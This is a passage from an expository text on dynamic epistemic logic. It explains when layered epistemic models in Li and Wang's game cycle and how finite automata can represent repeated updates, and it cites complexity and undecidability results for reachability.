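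However, the layers eventually repeat if everyone sees every move and there are finitely many game states and starting situations. Two situations are then linked only if they result from the same moves, so a connected group of situations can never be larger than the starting model. Only finitely many kinds of group are therefore possible, and the kinds in one layer determine the kinds in the next. Some collection of kinds must eventually recur, and the layers cycle from then on. Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for the ordinary product update, in which public actions can generate only finitely many different models.

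Li and Wang's game can also have a finite description when its layers never repeat. In *Automata Techniques for Epistemic Protocol Synthesis*, Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) represent repeated updates with finite automata, which are machines that read a sequence one step at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. Their result covers events whose preconditions and effects depend only on plain facts. The same method works for Li and Wang's update if the game and the starting model are finite. One automaton reads a play, tracks the game state and checks that every move is legal. Another reads two plays side by side and checks at each step whether a given player could tell them apart. In the example with Ann and Bob, the automata don't need to count the messages, however long the chain becomes.

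Aucher and colleagues use such descriptions to compute whether any sequence of events leads to a given state of knowledge. The calculation can be extremely slow, since their bound on its running time gains another exponential with each level of nested knowledge. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether two cooperating players who must rely on their own observations can reach a goal, even when actions depend only on plain facts.
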